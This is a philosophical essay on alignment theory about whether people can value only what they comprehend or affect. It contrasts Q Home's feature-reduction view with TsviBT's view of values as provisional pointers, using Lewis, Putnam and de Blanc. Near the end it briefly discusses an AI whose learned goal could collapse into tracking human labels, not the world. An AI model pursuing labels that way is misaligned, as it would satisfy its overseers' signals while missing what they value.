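In these experiments, complexity made goals harder to pursue but didn't rule them out. That fits Q Home's ranking of things by how likely people are to care about them, and gives no sign of a cutoff. But the participants pursued these goals briefly and because someone asked them to, which may be very different from loving something for its own sake.

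### How far small steps can lead

Even if every new value resembles an old one, today's values need not resemble the first ones. Latin changed into French gradually enough that each generation could talk to its parents, yet an ancient Roman could not talk to a modern Parisian. Ideas of fairness may have changed as much. A child who wants an equal slice of cake can see how the cake is divided. Adults also want to be fair to people who will be born in three hundred years, and it is much harder to understand what that involves.

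Q Home argues that technology has so far not radically changed most fundamental human values. A commenter had objected that what is easy depends on technology, since pink paint is easy to get only because an industry already makes it. Q Home replied that either technology has never deeply changed what people can easily optimise or comprehend, or people have never used it that way for most of their fundamental values, or both. Otherwise, according to Q Home, we would believe that technology had radically changed those values at some point, and we would see life without it as lacking most of what matters.

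Most of us don't see it that way, and readily believe that people in the Stone Age had friends and loved their children. But this only shows that old values have survived, and people may have added new ones. Someone today might care for its own sake whether a beetle species on another continent survives, and still recognise that a life without this concern could be good. Q Home cites no history or anthropology to support the claim. The word "fundamental" also makes the claim hard to test, because one can always describe a new value as a variation on an old one.

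### Caring about what nobody can change

People care about things they cannot influence, but Q Home's argument treats being unable to optimise a thing, like being unable to comprehend it, as an obstacle to valuing it. A widow may want her husband to have died without pain, and she may care about this more than about anything she can change. People also feel for the victims of massacres that happened centuries ago, and for strangers they will never meet.

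Q Home's April wording covers all these cases because it uses "or" and pain is easy to comprehend. The word "optimise" can therefore only widen that version of the claim. The stricter February wording in *Half-baked idea* would exclude them, since grief is hardly one of the special philosophical reasons it exempts.

Q Home could reply that pain is the kind of thing people can relieve, even if no one can now relieve this man's pain. The February wording would then be consistent with his case, but only if it referred to kinds of things rather than particular cases, and almost every human concern would meet that condition.

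The idea that values grow out of earlier values explains these cases quite well. The widow began to love her husband when she could help him, and she still loves him now that she can't. Sympathy for people long dead probably grew out of sympathy for people nearby. But even if both explanations are right, people now care, for its own sake, about something that nobody can optimise.

Augustine's remark that love without hope is lukewarm at best seems to give only limited support to the "optimise" half of the claim, because he was writing about study. Just before this remark, he distinguishes seeing how good a thing is from desiring it "as within his own capacity", and hope matters most to the desire. A student who gives up hope may well lose interest, but a mother still loves her dead son deeply even if she has no hope of seeing him again.

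We can therefore learn more about what people try to do than about what they love by looking at what they can affect. The two are easy to confuse because people's behaviour shows only the concerns they have some power over.

Religion is a harder case because believers, including both sides at Tegernsee, have often said that they cannot comprehend what they love. Paul told the Corinthians that God had prepared things no eye had seen for those who love him. Resemblance can explain much of this love, since believers call God a father or a king and imagine heaven as a banquet or a city. But it does not settle what they end up loving because, as Aquinas argued, what leads people to love God need not be their reason for loving him.

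The hope of heaven also suggests that, to care about something, people need only believe they can affect it. Many believers have lived strictly to get to heaven. If there is no heaven, none of them could have improved their chances of reaching it, yet they cared about it greatly. Q Home says the restriction claim holds however wrong our beliefs about the world are, so this hope cannot have depended on people's actual power to optimise what they hoped for.

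### Testing whether a value rests on something simpler

Q Home can answer each of these cases by pointing to something simpler, such as the husband while he was alive, a neighbour in pain, or a human father. But any two things resemble each other in some respect, so a defender can always connect any value to a simple one after the fact. If we accept every such connection, no discovery about people could count against the argument.

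The answer is testable if it predicts what happens when the simpler thing loses its value. If love of the complex thing still depends on the simple one, it should fade too. The devaluation experiments in Rigoli's review work this way, and their results were mixed. When the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. Human lives provide rougher tests. Someone may first love music because it means an evening with their father, then fall out with him and go on loving music. The father explains how the love began, but not what the person loves now.

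Q Home could also say in advance which resemblances count and how close they have to be. Molinaro and Collins did something similar on a small scale. They used the structure of a set of goals to predict how well people would learn to pursue them, but nobody has done this for friendship, justice or the love of God.

Even a successful test of this kind would only show what a value depends on. To show that there are limits on what people can value, Q Home needs a claim about what people care about in God, a friend or a dead husband.

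## How caring about an incomprehensible thing might be caring about its features

A commenter on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* offered friendship as a counterexample to the restriction claim, since nobody fully comprehends a friend. Q Home replied that such a preference only appears to be about the incomprehensible thing itself, and is really about those of its properties that people can comprehend.

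A preference that seems to be about an incomprehensible object can be restated so that it mentions only the features of the object that the person can grasp. Suppose an old woman who knows nothing about circuits wants to keep her radio. She does know that it picks up the station she likes and that it belonged to her late husband. Restated, her preference is for a radio that picks up that station and has that history. If this covers everything she wants, she never cared about the circuits for their own sake, and her preference is consistent with the claim that humans can only care about things they could comprehend or affect.

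An object can have features that examining it would not reveal. An engineer could not tell from inspecting the radio that it had belonged to the husband, but that fact about it is easy to comprehend. The reduction would fail without such features, because much of what people value in a thing is its connection to their lives.

### What Augustine's student loves instead

Augustine used much the same procedure when he argued that students do not really love the subjects they have yet to learn. For each apparent love of something unknown, he looked for something known that could be the object of that love instead. The New Advent text of *On the Trinity* contains at least four such alternatives.

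One such feature is belonging to a known kind. Augustine says that people who have seen many beautiful things know in general what beauty is, so when they hear others praise something beautiful they have never seen, they picture it using things they have seen. If they later meet it and it matches the picture, they can truthfully tell it "I was already loving you", because they knew it in its likeness. If it doesn't match, they may not love it at all, and any love they do feel begins only then.

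Someone might also care about a known result of the thing they can't comprehend. For example, a man who can't yet read might care about sending letters, which he already understands.

The unknown thing may also belong to something known. This is how Augustine explains the man who wants to know what *temetum* means. When asked why the word matters to him, the man answers that he might hear or read it one day and not understand it. Once he learns that it is an obsolete word for wine, he may still want to remember it for the sake of old books. But if he has no use for the books either, Augustine says, he may decide that the word isn't worth remembering. He loses interest in the word once it is no longer connected to what he loved, which was understanding other people.

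The last candidate is knowing itself, which is what Augustine thinks people love when they are curious about everything.

Of Augustine's cases, only the known kind closely resembles Q Home's reduction, because only there does the person love features that the object itself is supposed to have. The man who wants to write letters values the skill for what it brings about, so his case doesn't challenge a claim about intrinsic caring. The man who asks about *temetum* loves something about language in general, and nothing about wine. Augustine was therefore willing to move a person's love from the unknown thing to almost anything known that was connected with it. Q Home's narrower proposal is that people do care about the incomprehensible thing, but only in certain respects.

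### A number generator and a friend

Q Home illustrates the proposal with a pseudorandom number generator, the kind of program that makes events in a video game seem to happen by chance. Its numbers look random, but a fixed rule determines all of them from a starting number. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested an early rule of this kind in 1946, squaring a number and keeping the middle digits. If the starting number is 1111, its square is 1234321, or 01234321 with eight digits, and the middle four digits give the next number, 2343. Squaring 2343 gives 05489649, so the number after that is 4896.

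The number the program holds at a given moment is its state, and the rule is its algorithm. A player sees neither, and notices only that a chest sometimes contains gold and sometimes doesn't.

Suppose a player wants the generator to be in state 4896 when she opens a chest. To achieve this, or even to explain why 4896 is better than 4897, she would have to know how the state changes and what the game does with it. She might instead want the generator to work in a specific way, such as by squaring numbers rather than multiplying them by seven, but she can't want this without knowing something about such rules. According to Q Home, both goals might be incomprehensible.

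But the player can also want the game's makers to leave the present algorithm unchanged, whatever it is, and Q Home counts this goal as comprehensible. The player only needs to know what it means for something to stay the same, not whether the program squares or multiplies. A friend who understands the program no better than she does could check that it hasn't changed by comparing today's code with last year's, character by character.

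Q Home makes a similar point about taste. Anyone who has eaten strawberries can want them to keep tasting the same, even though a person might need to know chemistry to want particular chemicals to produce particular tastes.

The words "whatever it is" can't be all that makes these wishes easy. If they were, someone could just as easily want a diamond's quantum entanglements to stay as they are, whatever they are, and Q Home ranks entanglements as the thing about a diamond that people are least likely to care about. The behavioural sense of "comprehend" explains the difference. A game's algorithm normally doesn't change, which is the easiest behaviour to follow. Entanglements change constantly as light and air strike the stone, so keeping them fixed is as foreign to ordinary life as the entanglements themselves. This reading fits a footnote where Q Home writes that a player could quite naturally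 care about the existence of the number generator, because its existence is much easier to comprehend than its current value.

Q Home thinks caring about a friend is similar. We can't follow everything that goes on in a friend's mind, and we don't have a preference about each of their thoughts. But we can want their mind to go on working in its own way, whatever that is. We would be horrified by an operation that changed their character, even if we knew no neuroscience.

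The comparison is weaker than it looks, even setting aside the objection that friends care about the person rather than any of the person's features. To want something to stay the same, you need some idea of what would count as a change. Suppose a programmer rewrote the game's generator in another language so that it produced the same numbers faster. Whether this preserves the algorithm depends on what the player wanted to keep, and she can't decide that without thinking about what an algorithm is.

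What counts as staying the same is much harder to define for a friend. Friends change their opinions, recover from depression and grow up, and we would worry about someone whose mind worked at fifty exactly as it had at fifteen. So we don't want the present "algorithm" of a friend's mind preserved the way a player might want a game's to be. Q Home could answer by adding features, such as that the changes come from the friend's own experience and that the friend welcomes them. People understand these features well enough, but together they make a much more complicated wish than the wish that something stay the same.

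### The doctor's unfinished sentences

People can also reason about a thing they know only through its connections to other things. Q Home imagines a doctor talking to a patient who can't comprehend how the human body works. The doctor refers to whatever the patient can't understand as "something incomprehensible", and says that it can kill the patient, that it must be changed for the patient to avoid dying, or just that it is where the patient's body is.

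In a more complicated statement, the doctor warns that something can destroy a certain part of the patient, which is the most similar thing to "you" and causes "you". For a patient who has never heard of brains, this is quite a good description of one and enough reason to protect it. In another statement, the doctor wants to change something incomprehensible in the patient's body and hasn't considered whether the change is necessary. Although the patient learns nothing about their body from this, they learn that the doctor doesn't respect their values.

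Q Home generalises the example. Even if a person cannot comprehend a variable, they can understand which familiar variable it most resembles, whether it causes that familiar variable, where it is, whether a change in it would help or harm what they value, and whether the change is necessary. The reduction restates the patient's preferences as preferences about these features. The patient wants whatever is killing them to stop, and wants nobody to interfere with their body needlessly, without wanting any particular thing to happen to an enzyme.

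Someone with a richer picture of the world can often find out what a simpler description refers to, if it refers to anything. For example, an uneducated patient might tell a doctor that something inside their body moves from one hand to the other, or that something keeps expanding below their chest. Q Home says the doctor will either know whether they have a scientific explanation that fits or know that looking for one would take too many resources. The expanding thing could be a tumour or trapped gas, and the thing that moves between the hands may not exist.

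Q Home concludes that the patient understands "everything relevant to your values". This is too strong, because what the patient understands depends on what the doctor chooses to mention. Suppose the treatment saves the patient's life but dulls their love for their children. The patient could understand this and would care about it a great deal, but if the doctor never thinks to mention it, the patient has no way of noticing the omission. So even if what the patient wants is a set of features they can understand, they may be unable to judge whether a particular treatment provides them.

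### The replacement test

The reduction has a simple mathematical form. Write *u*(*x*) for how much a person values a thing *x*, and *f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₙ(*x*) for its features. The person's preference reduces to these features if there is some function *v* such that

*u*(*x*) = *v*(*f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₙ(*x*)).

In other words, once we know the features, we know the value, and nothing else about *x* makes any difference.

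Such a function *v* exists exactly when the person places the same value on any two things that share all the listed features. If *v* exists, two things with the same features give it the same inputs, so they must get the same value. Conversely, if things with the same features always have the same value, we can define *v* by assigning each combination of features the value shared by the things that have it.

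We can test this by asking whether a person would be indifferent to replacing the thing they value with another that has the same comprehensible features. If so, the preference reduces to those features, at least as far as this replacement can show.

Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments. One blocks an enzyme and the other alters some genes, and the patient can't follow how either works. The patient understands only how many years of life each treatment will give and how many weeks of nausea it will cause, and values a year ten times as much as avoiding a week of nausea:

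*v* = 10 × years − weeks of nausea.

The enzyme treatment gives six years and causes twenty weeks of nausea, so its value is 60 − 20 = 40. The gene treatment gives five years and causes four weeks of nausea, so its value is 50 − 4 = 46, and the patient chooses it.

To test the reduction, the doctor offers to replace the gene treatment with an implant that also gives five years and causes four weeks of nausea. If the patient says it makes no difference, the mechanism doesn't matter to them. But suppose the patient learns that the implant contains pig tissue and values it at 30 instead of 46. Then no function of years and nausea alone can describe what the patient values, because it would have to assign both 46 and 30 to the same inputs, 5 and 4.

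But we can easily repair the reduction by adding a third feature, which equals 1 if a treatment uses animal tissue and 0 if it doesn't, and subtracting 16 times this feature from the value. The implant's value is then 50 − 4 − 16 = 30, as it should be. The patient can understand where the tissue came from, so the test failed only because the list was incomplete. The patient would refute the reduction only if they still preferred one treatment after the list included every feature they could comprehend.

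Economists already use this idea for less serious decisions. Lancaster (1976), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, assumed that consumers have preferences about the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, made the replacement test an axiom, which says that people are indifferent between options that are alike in all the properties that motivate them.

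In Dietrich and List's theory, though, the properties that motivate a person can change. In their example, a person chooses between four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or not and healthy or not. Someone who considers both properties likes the sweet and healthy cake best, then the one that is only healthy, then the one that is only sweet, then the one that is neither. If the same person thinks only about sweetness, they are indifferent between the two sweet cakes. Their underlying ranking of combinations of properties is the same, but they are considering fewer properties.

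Dietrich and List prove that their axiom and a second one together guarantee a single stable ranking of this kind behind a person's changing preferences. Under the second axiom, attending to a further property does not change a person's preference between two options that both lack it. They also assume that if a person could attend to either of two sets of properties, they could attend to just the properties the sets share.

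For this reason, one answer to the replacement test doesn't settle much. A patient who is indifferent between two treatments today may not have thought about where the tissue comes from.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out another way the results can mislead. He imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, the colour of the cup predicts every choice this person makes, even though they don't care about it. To find out what they care about, we would have to pour the coffee into a blue cup. Similarly, if every treatment that gave the patient more years also came in larger pills, a list that mentioned only pill size might fit all the patient's choices.

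Schwarz also distinguishes what people ultimately care about from facts that help them work out how to get it. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but people who carry umbrellas care about staying warm and dry, not about the rain. If the reduction is to apply to intrinsic caring, the list should include only what a person ultimately cares about.

The reduction may seem impossible to refute, as Q Home's appeal to resemblance did, because a defender can always add more features to the list. Dietrich and List answer a similar worry about their own theory by fixing part of it in advance. Suppose we claim that at most three yes-or-no properties can motivate a person at once. These give 2³ = 8 combinations, so the person can rank options on at most eight levels. Someone who ranked nine cakes without a tie would prove the claim wrong. Q Home could make the reduction testable in the same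 way by saying beforehand which features, such as those of a friend, are supposed to matter.

### Defining a thing by what it does

The patient can talk about what is killing them without knowing what it is. Q Home compares the patient's reasoning to "Ramsification", a method named after Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher who thought that scientific theories could do without their special vocabulary. The philosopher David Lewis turned Ramsey's idea into a general method of definition, so it is also called the Ramsey–Lewis method.

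Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, divides the words of a new theory into those that the theory introduces and those that people already understood. The old words don't have to describe anything one can observe, as long as people understand them. Suppose a doctor makes up a word and tells a patient:

*Morbin is in your liver. It makes you tired, and it will kill you within two years unless a surgeon removes it.*

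"Morbin" is the only new word. To get the Ramsey sentence, we take it out and say instead that something or other fits the description:

*There is something in your liver that makes you tired and that will kill you within two years unless a surgeon removes it.*

The patient understands every word of this. If we write the doctor's theory as *T*[morbin], the Ramsey sentence is ∃*x* *T*[*x*], which means that the theory is true of at least one thing *x*. Lewis then defines morbin as the only thing of which the theory is true. So a person can define something without knowing what it is, as long as they know its role, that is, what it does and how it relates to other things.

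Very little is lost in the translation, because the Ramsey sentence has exactly the same consequences as the original theory among sentences that use only the old words. So a patient who knows only the Ramsey sentence can work out everything the doctor's statement implies in words the patient understands, such as that they should probably see a surgeon soon. This gives Q Home a precise version of the doctor example, though it still covers only what the doctor said.

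The method doesn't show that people care only about roles, however. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates it with a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and explains what each of them did. The guests know X only as whoever did certain things, such as firing three shots into the study. But X is a person, and when the guests learn that the story is true only of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, they have to conclude that X is Plum. The role lets them talk about Plum before they know who he is. So Lewis thought the method vindicated a theory's new words and did not do away with the things they named.

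A role can therefore enter into a preference in two ways. Suppose a woman says she wants her doctor to be happy. She may want this for whoever is treating her, in which case she will want it for her next doctor instead when she changes practice. Or she may mean a particular man whom she has come to like, and go on wishing him well after he retires. In the second case, she uses his role to identify him, but it is not what she cares about in him.

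*How to Define Theoretical Terms* warns of a similar ambiguity. If we define a property by its role, we can refer to that property, "whatever it is", and still recognise that something else might have played the role. A sentence about that case may concern the property that actually plays the role or the one that would have played it. A preference that describes its object by a role is ambiguous in the same way. The reduction fits people who care about whatever plays the role, but it doesn't obviously fit those who care about the particular thing that happens to play it.

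### When several things fit the description, or none

Lewis's definition requires exactly one thing to play the role. If the detective's story were also true of Green, White and Scarlet, Lewis would be inclined to call the story false and to say that "X" names nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. "X" would also fail to name anybody if the story were true of nobody, like "the moon of Venus", since Venus has no moons.

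This causes little trouble when people want a thing only for its effects. If a patient has two growths that each fit the doctor's description, "morbin" names neither by Lewis's rule, but the patient will still want the surgeon to remove both. The patient wants to live, regardless of how many growths there are.

It is harder to explain caring by a thing's features when people care about the thing for its own sake. Suppose a reader loves the unknown author of an old book of poems, and scholars then discover that two people wrote it. The reader might now love both of them, or only the one who wrote the best poems, or might decide that it was the poems they loved all along. Neither the description "the author of these poems" nor the list of features that led to the reader's love settles the matter.

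The rule is also too strict because descriptions are often slightly wrong. Lewis supposes that the detective says Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was 11:37. The story is then strictly true of nobody, but we would still say that Y is Peacock. Lewis therefore lets a name apply to whatever fits the description best, provided that the fit is close enough and nothing else fits equally well. He admits that closeness of fit is hard to analyse. If a doctor describes a growth as being in the wrong part of the liver, the mistake won't matter to the patient, but someone has to judge which mistakes do matter, and the list of features alone doesn't settle that.

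Lewis observes that a stronger theory is less likely to be true of several things but more likely to be true of none. The same holds for a person who tries to say exactly what they love in something they don't understand. A description with only a few features will fit many things, and adding a great many more may leave nothing that fits.

Some of the best support for the reduction comes from cases in which nothing fits the description. Lewis points out that "Santa Claus" has a meaning although it names nobody, because we know what the world would have to be like for it to name someone. A child can love Santa Claus, and since he doesn't exist, that love can hardly depend on anything beyond what people have told the child about him. The same is true of a person who may want ghosts to be happy. In these cases the comprehensible features are all there is to care about, which shows that such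 features can be enough. It doesn't follow that people who love something real love only its comprehensible features.

### Being this very thing

The old woman's radio had belonged to her husband. Suppose he had bought two radios of the same model and used both equally, and a relative offers her the other one in exchange for hers. The two are alike in every feature on her list, but she may still prefer to keep the one she has.

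A defender of the reduction could add "being this very radio" to the list of features. Nothing else has this feature, so no replacement can match the radio in every respect. But then nobody can fail the test, whatever they care about, even if it is one particular quantum entanglement. In the mathematical version, the features identify *x* exactly, so we can always define *v* to give each thing the same value as *u*.

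Metaphysicians face the same difficulty with the principle that no two objects share all their properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* explains that the principle is trivially true if being identical with a certain object counts as a property, since no other object could have it. Elgin disagrees in *The Triviality of the Identity of Indiscernibles*, arguing that such properties do not make the principle trivial because we cannot express them for objects that are otherwise exactly alike. Adams (1979), in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, distinguishes an object's "thisness", which is being that particular thing, from its "suchness", which is what it is like.

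The reduction is a substantive claim about people, and one that might be false, only if its list of features leaves out thisness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) describes an alternative history of the world that differs from the actual one only in that you don't exist and someone called Double is in your place. Double has all your mental and physical qualities. Your friends couldn't tell the difference, but if they would rather that you existed than Double, their preference doesn't reduce to what you are like. Psychologists have used imaginary duplicates to study how people judge such cases.

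Q Home could reply that being this very radio is an easy feature to comprehend. The woman can keep track of her radio by leaving it on the shelf, and a caveman could keep track of his spear the same way. This is true in the behavioural sense of "comprehend", and it protects the restriction claim from the example. But the reduction no longer explains anything, because it now amounts to the claim that she cares about this radio because it is this radio. Someone who thinks that people value things themselves would say the same.

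This difficulty doesn't arise for Q Home's number generator, because two machines can run the same algorithm. A player who wants the current algorithm preserved, whatever it is, should be just as happy with an exact copy of the game. If caring about a friend works similarly, we should be just as happy with an exact copy of the friend.

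## The opposing view: people value things they have yet to understand

An exact copy of a friend would be as hard to understand as the friend, so someone who would happily accept the copy could still deny that they love only the features they can comprehend. TsviBT, another writer on AI alignment, offered friendship as a counterexample in a comment responding to Q Home. That objection concerned what people have yet to learn about their friends, not copies.

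Under *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, TsviBT wrote that human values are "essentially provisional" and compared them to pointers that nobody can fully dereference. In programming, a pointer stores an address, and dereferencing it means fetching what is at that address. Friendship points to another mind, which a person still doesn't fully know after forty years. TsviBT thinks this is part of the point of friendship, because a friend "can always surprise you". Fun also points to something not yet understood, since it involves novelty, which by definition goes beyond what a person already understands.

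A person who holds a provisional value therefore cares about something they do not yet fully understand, and expects to learn more about what it involves.

We want to hear what a particular friend will think of next, and we can't describe it until we hear it. Q Home could add "being surprising" to the list of the friend's comprehensible features, but a random-number generator is surprising too, and nobody wants its company. Q Home also suggests that we want a friend's mind to go on working in its own way "whatever it is", but that phrase leaves most of what we love in the friend undescribed.

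When Q Home proposed the reduction, TsviBT replied that it was about "short timescale implementations of values", not human values. A mother might want her daughter to flourish. When the girl is two, this means that she eats, sleeps and doesn't fall down the stairs. At twelve it means having friends, and at thirty it may mean work that the mother has never heard of. If the mother's value were just the features she had in mind at the time, it would have been replaced by a different value every few years. It is more natural to think that she wanted one thing throughout and kept finding out what it involved.

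### Wants that are still unfinished

TsviBT had given a fuller account two years earlier in *Human wanting* (2023), an essay about what it means to want something deeply. Someone who does so uses new knowledge and skills to bring the thing about, interprets it sensibly where its meaning is unclear, and does not pursue it so far that it stops being good. They continue to do all this as they learn more and revise even very basic ideas. They also want to continue, and they notice when they start to slip.

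An eighteen-year-old who wants to be a good doctor may think mainly of making brilliant diagnoses. Ten years later, she knows that being a good doctor also involves telling a family that someone has died, and admitting when she doesn't know what is wrong. She would not normally say that she has replaced her old ambition with a new one. From the start, she treated her idea of a good doctor as open to correction, which made her value provisional rather than merely vague.

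The essay also describes different kinds of human wants. Some concern things a person already understands well enough, such as riding a bike. Others come before understanding, as when someone likes a subculture without a clear idea of who belongs to it or what a subculture is. A person who wants to express themselves through art still has to work out what "expression" and "themselves" mean. TsviBT distinguishes wants that are supposed to eventually have a settled meaning, such as wanting to understand algebraic topology (a branch of mathematics), from those that are not, such as wanting to feel happy.

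This catalogue lists provisional wants as one kind among many, so it doesn't support the essay's closing claim that human wanting is provisional in general. TsviBT also admits doubt about whether all the marks of deep wanting go together, even in people. But opponents of the restriction claim need only a few common values that people hold for their own sake and that extend beyond what people could comprehend.

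In *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), TsviBT gives an example of how a list of comprehensible features might leave something out. Suppose we are explaining a game between two grandmasters to a beginner at chess. One player is weakening the other's pawn chain, a diagonal line of pawns that protect each other. The beginner knows about attacking a queen with a knight, but no combination of such ideas translates "weakening the pawn chain". We could explain pawn by pawn that the bishop attacks the f2 pawn, which defends the e3 pawn, which defends the d4 pawn, but by the end we would have taught the beginner the new concept.

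So a beginner who wants to play beautifully wants something they don't yet have the vocabulary to express. But chess is a doubtful model for values, because even a beginner understands checkmate. If the beginner only wants to win, pawn chains matter as a means to a goal they already understand, and the restriction claim is only about what people care about for its own sake. Friendship has no such easily understood goal, so it is a better example for TsviBT than chess.

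### Gold before chemistry

TsviBT's talk of pointers has a close parallel in the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that two assumptions philosophers had long held cannot both be true: that knowing a word's meaning is being in a certain state of mind, and that the meaning determines which things the word applies to.

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a complicated chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, no one on either planet knows the chemical makeup of the liquid they drink. An Englishman called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth may share every thought and feeling, but when Oscar says "water" he is talking about H₂O, and his double is talking about XYZ. Because their minds are alike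 and their words apply to different things, something outside their minds must help determine what their words mean. Philosophers call this view externalism.

Oscar can talk about H₂O without having heard of hydrogen because of how people teach such words. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Researchers have to find out what makes two samples the same liquid, which may take any amount of time, and later research can overturn their answer. The teacher also assumes that the glass holds what people usually call water, and will withdraw the definition if it turns out to hold gin.

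This works for what philosophers call natural kinds. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, described them as classes whose usual features are "held together" or explained by deeper mechanisms. Gold is a standard example. Suppose Archimedes had a piece of metal that passed every ancient Greek test for gold but would fail a modern laboratory's tests. According to Putnam, it was never gold, and Archimedes was wrong to call it that. He would have begun to doubt it if we had shown him that it separated into two metals when melted, and he would have agreed with us once we explained how its structure differed from that of his other pieces.

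While writing about words, Putnam mentioned in passing that most people who wear a gold wedding ring want it to be gold and not just to look like it. Suppose a woman in 1700 wants a gold ring, and a jeweller sells her one made of a lookalike that no test of her time could tell from gold. If she wanted only the features of gold that she understood, such as its colour, weight and resistance to tarnish, she got what she wanted. But if she later learned the truth, she would probably feel cheated, even if she had never meant to sell the ring. So she seems to have wanted the element itself, which nobody in 1700 knew much about.

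The philosopher Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He described a man who knows a good deal about his arthritis and comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. In that community his fear is correct, but it is not about arthritis as we know it, so what he fears depends partly on how the people around him use the word.

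Desires can depend on other people's knowledge too. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and relied on people who could. Someone else who can't tell them apart might want an elm planted on her grandmother's grave because her grandmother loved elms. If the gardener plants a beech, she doesn't get what she wanted, even if she never finds out.

These examples support TsviBT less directly than they seem to. Oscar's desire for a drink of water is about H₂O, but a glass of XYZ would satisfy him completely because he only wants to quench his thirst. So what a desire refers to can differ from what the person cares about. The wedding ring is a stronger example because the woman does care about the difference. Even there, Putnam relied on his sense of how people would react and cited no experiment. Some buyers, who like gold for its colour, would gladly keep the lookalike.

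The gold and elm cases are also consistent with the restriction claim, which concerns what people could comprehend. Anyone could learn to tell an elm from a beech, and gold passes Q Home's test just as the caveman's spear does. But the cases do challenge the reduction, because they suggest that people can care about a thing's hidden nature as well as the features they grasp.

### Whatever these samples are

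Descriptivists hold that a word or thought is about a thing because the thing fits a description the person has in mind. A descriptivist can answer that the woman in 1700 did have a suitable description. She wanted her ring to have the same hidden nature, whatever it is, as the metal that everyone around her called gold. She understood each part of that description, and by it she would reject the lookalike, whose hidden nature is different. On this reading, Q Home can explain the gold case as easily as the video game case, where a player wants the makers to keep the current algorithm without knowing what it is.

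This is a good reply to the easiest version of the objection. But suppose the jeweller secretly replaced all the gold in the country with the lookalike. The ring would then have the same hidden nature as the metal that everyone around the woman called gold, so her description would be true of it. She would still think that her ring was not gold, and that the whole country had lost its gold.

The description seems to pick out the wrong thing because it can be read in two ways, which Putnam distinguishes for water. On the first reading, water in any possible situation is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff people point at in that situation. On the second, it is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff we point at in the actual world. Putnam argued that we mean it the second way, so a world with XYZ in its lakes has no water. He quotes Saul Kripke, who independently reached similar conclusions,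 for the general point that a name does not mean the same as a description, even if we use the description to fix what the name refers to. We go on using the name for that thing in situations where the description no longer fits it.

A descriptivist can repair the description by saying that the woman wants metal with the nature these samples actually have now. This gives the right answer about the jeweller's trick. But the words "these samples" point to a particular metal without describing it, so her double on Twin Earth could think the same words and want a different metal. The repaired description therefore includes part of what TsviBT meant by a pointer, because it leads to something whose nature neither woman knows.

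Samples also leave open what counts as being the same. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, a post by Demski, describes a serious case of this problem for a machine. An AI with a learned model of the world is shown situations that people have labelled as building a bridge or not, and it learns a rule that matches the labels. If its model of physics changes, it can relearn the rule from the same examples, so its goal seems to survive. But another rule will always fit at least as well, which is that a situation counts as building a bridge if people labelled it that way. No further example can exclude this rule, because anything people label as building a bridge will fit it. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which bridges exist and nobody labels them.

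The same difficulty applies to gold. All the samples known in 1700 were metal, came out of the ground and were called gold. People ignore irrelevant similarities to these samples, and they can usually say what they would think of an imaginary case. But doing so takes judgement that no one has written into the description.

After both replies, the two sides agree that the woman could want gold without knowing what it was, and that she had something comprehensible in mind that was enough to connect her desire to the right metal. They still disagree over whether her value consists of that thought or of what the thought leads to. This is partly a dispute over the word "value", and a descriptivist who includes the actual samples in the description has little left to argue about. The rest is about what people will do when they follow a pointer and find something they didn't expect.

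### When the world turns out differently

In the nineteenth century the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the name "jade" covered two minerals with different compositions, now known as nephrite and jadeite. If people had cared above all about a hidden nature shared by all the samples, they should have been dismayed to learn that there wasn't one. Instead, they went on calling both minerals jade and valuing both, which fits the view that they cared about features they could appreciate, such as toughness, colour and polish. The hidden nature therefore matters to people in some cases and not in others, and neither side can generalise from a single mineral.

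Someone who accepts the reduction should generally expect a value to follow the comprehensible features. If physics explains those features in a new way, nothing important has changed. If some of the features turn out to occur without the others, people will care about some and lose interest in the rest, and no further fact will show which response was right. Someone who believes in provisional values should expect people to treat the features as clues to what they value. People will investigate, give up some of the features they used to rely on, and conclude that they were mistaken about what they wanted.

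De Blanc called it an "ontological crisis" when a goal breaks down under a new model of the world. His translation method can be tested on a harder goal than reaching the end of the corridor. When the corridor turned out to have five positions instead of four, his program matched the two ends with near certainty, since the agent can see when it is at an end. The new middle position had no counterpart, so the program matched it to the old second position with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496.

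Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, with a utility of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. In the new corridor, the second position still gets 1. The middle position gets

0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 0 ≈ 0.5.

The method therefore gives half the value to a place the agent had never thought of. This is a reasonable compromise if the agent wanted to be roughly there, but wrong if it wanted to be exactly one step from the wall. The old model did not distinguish the two goals, so we cannot tell from it which one was right.

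De Blanc's method is closer to Q Home's position than to TsviBT's because it matches states by their behaviour. The old model of the woman in 1700 has one state for owning a gold ring and another for not owning one. The new model adds a third, owning the lookalike, which behaves almost exactly like gold. The method would match this third state to the old state of owning gold and give it full or nearly full value, but the woman herself would reject the ring. If she is right about her own values, a translation that preserves only behaviour can lose something that mattered to her.

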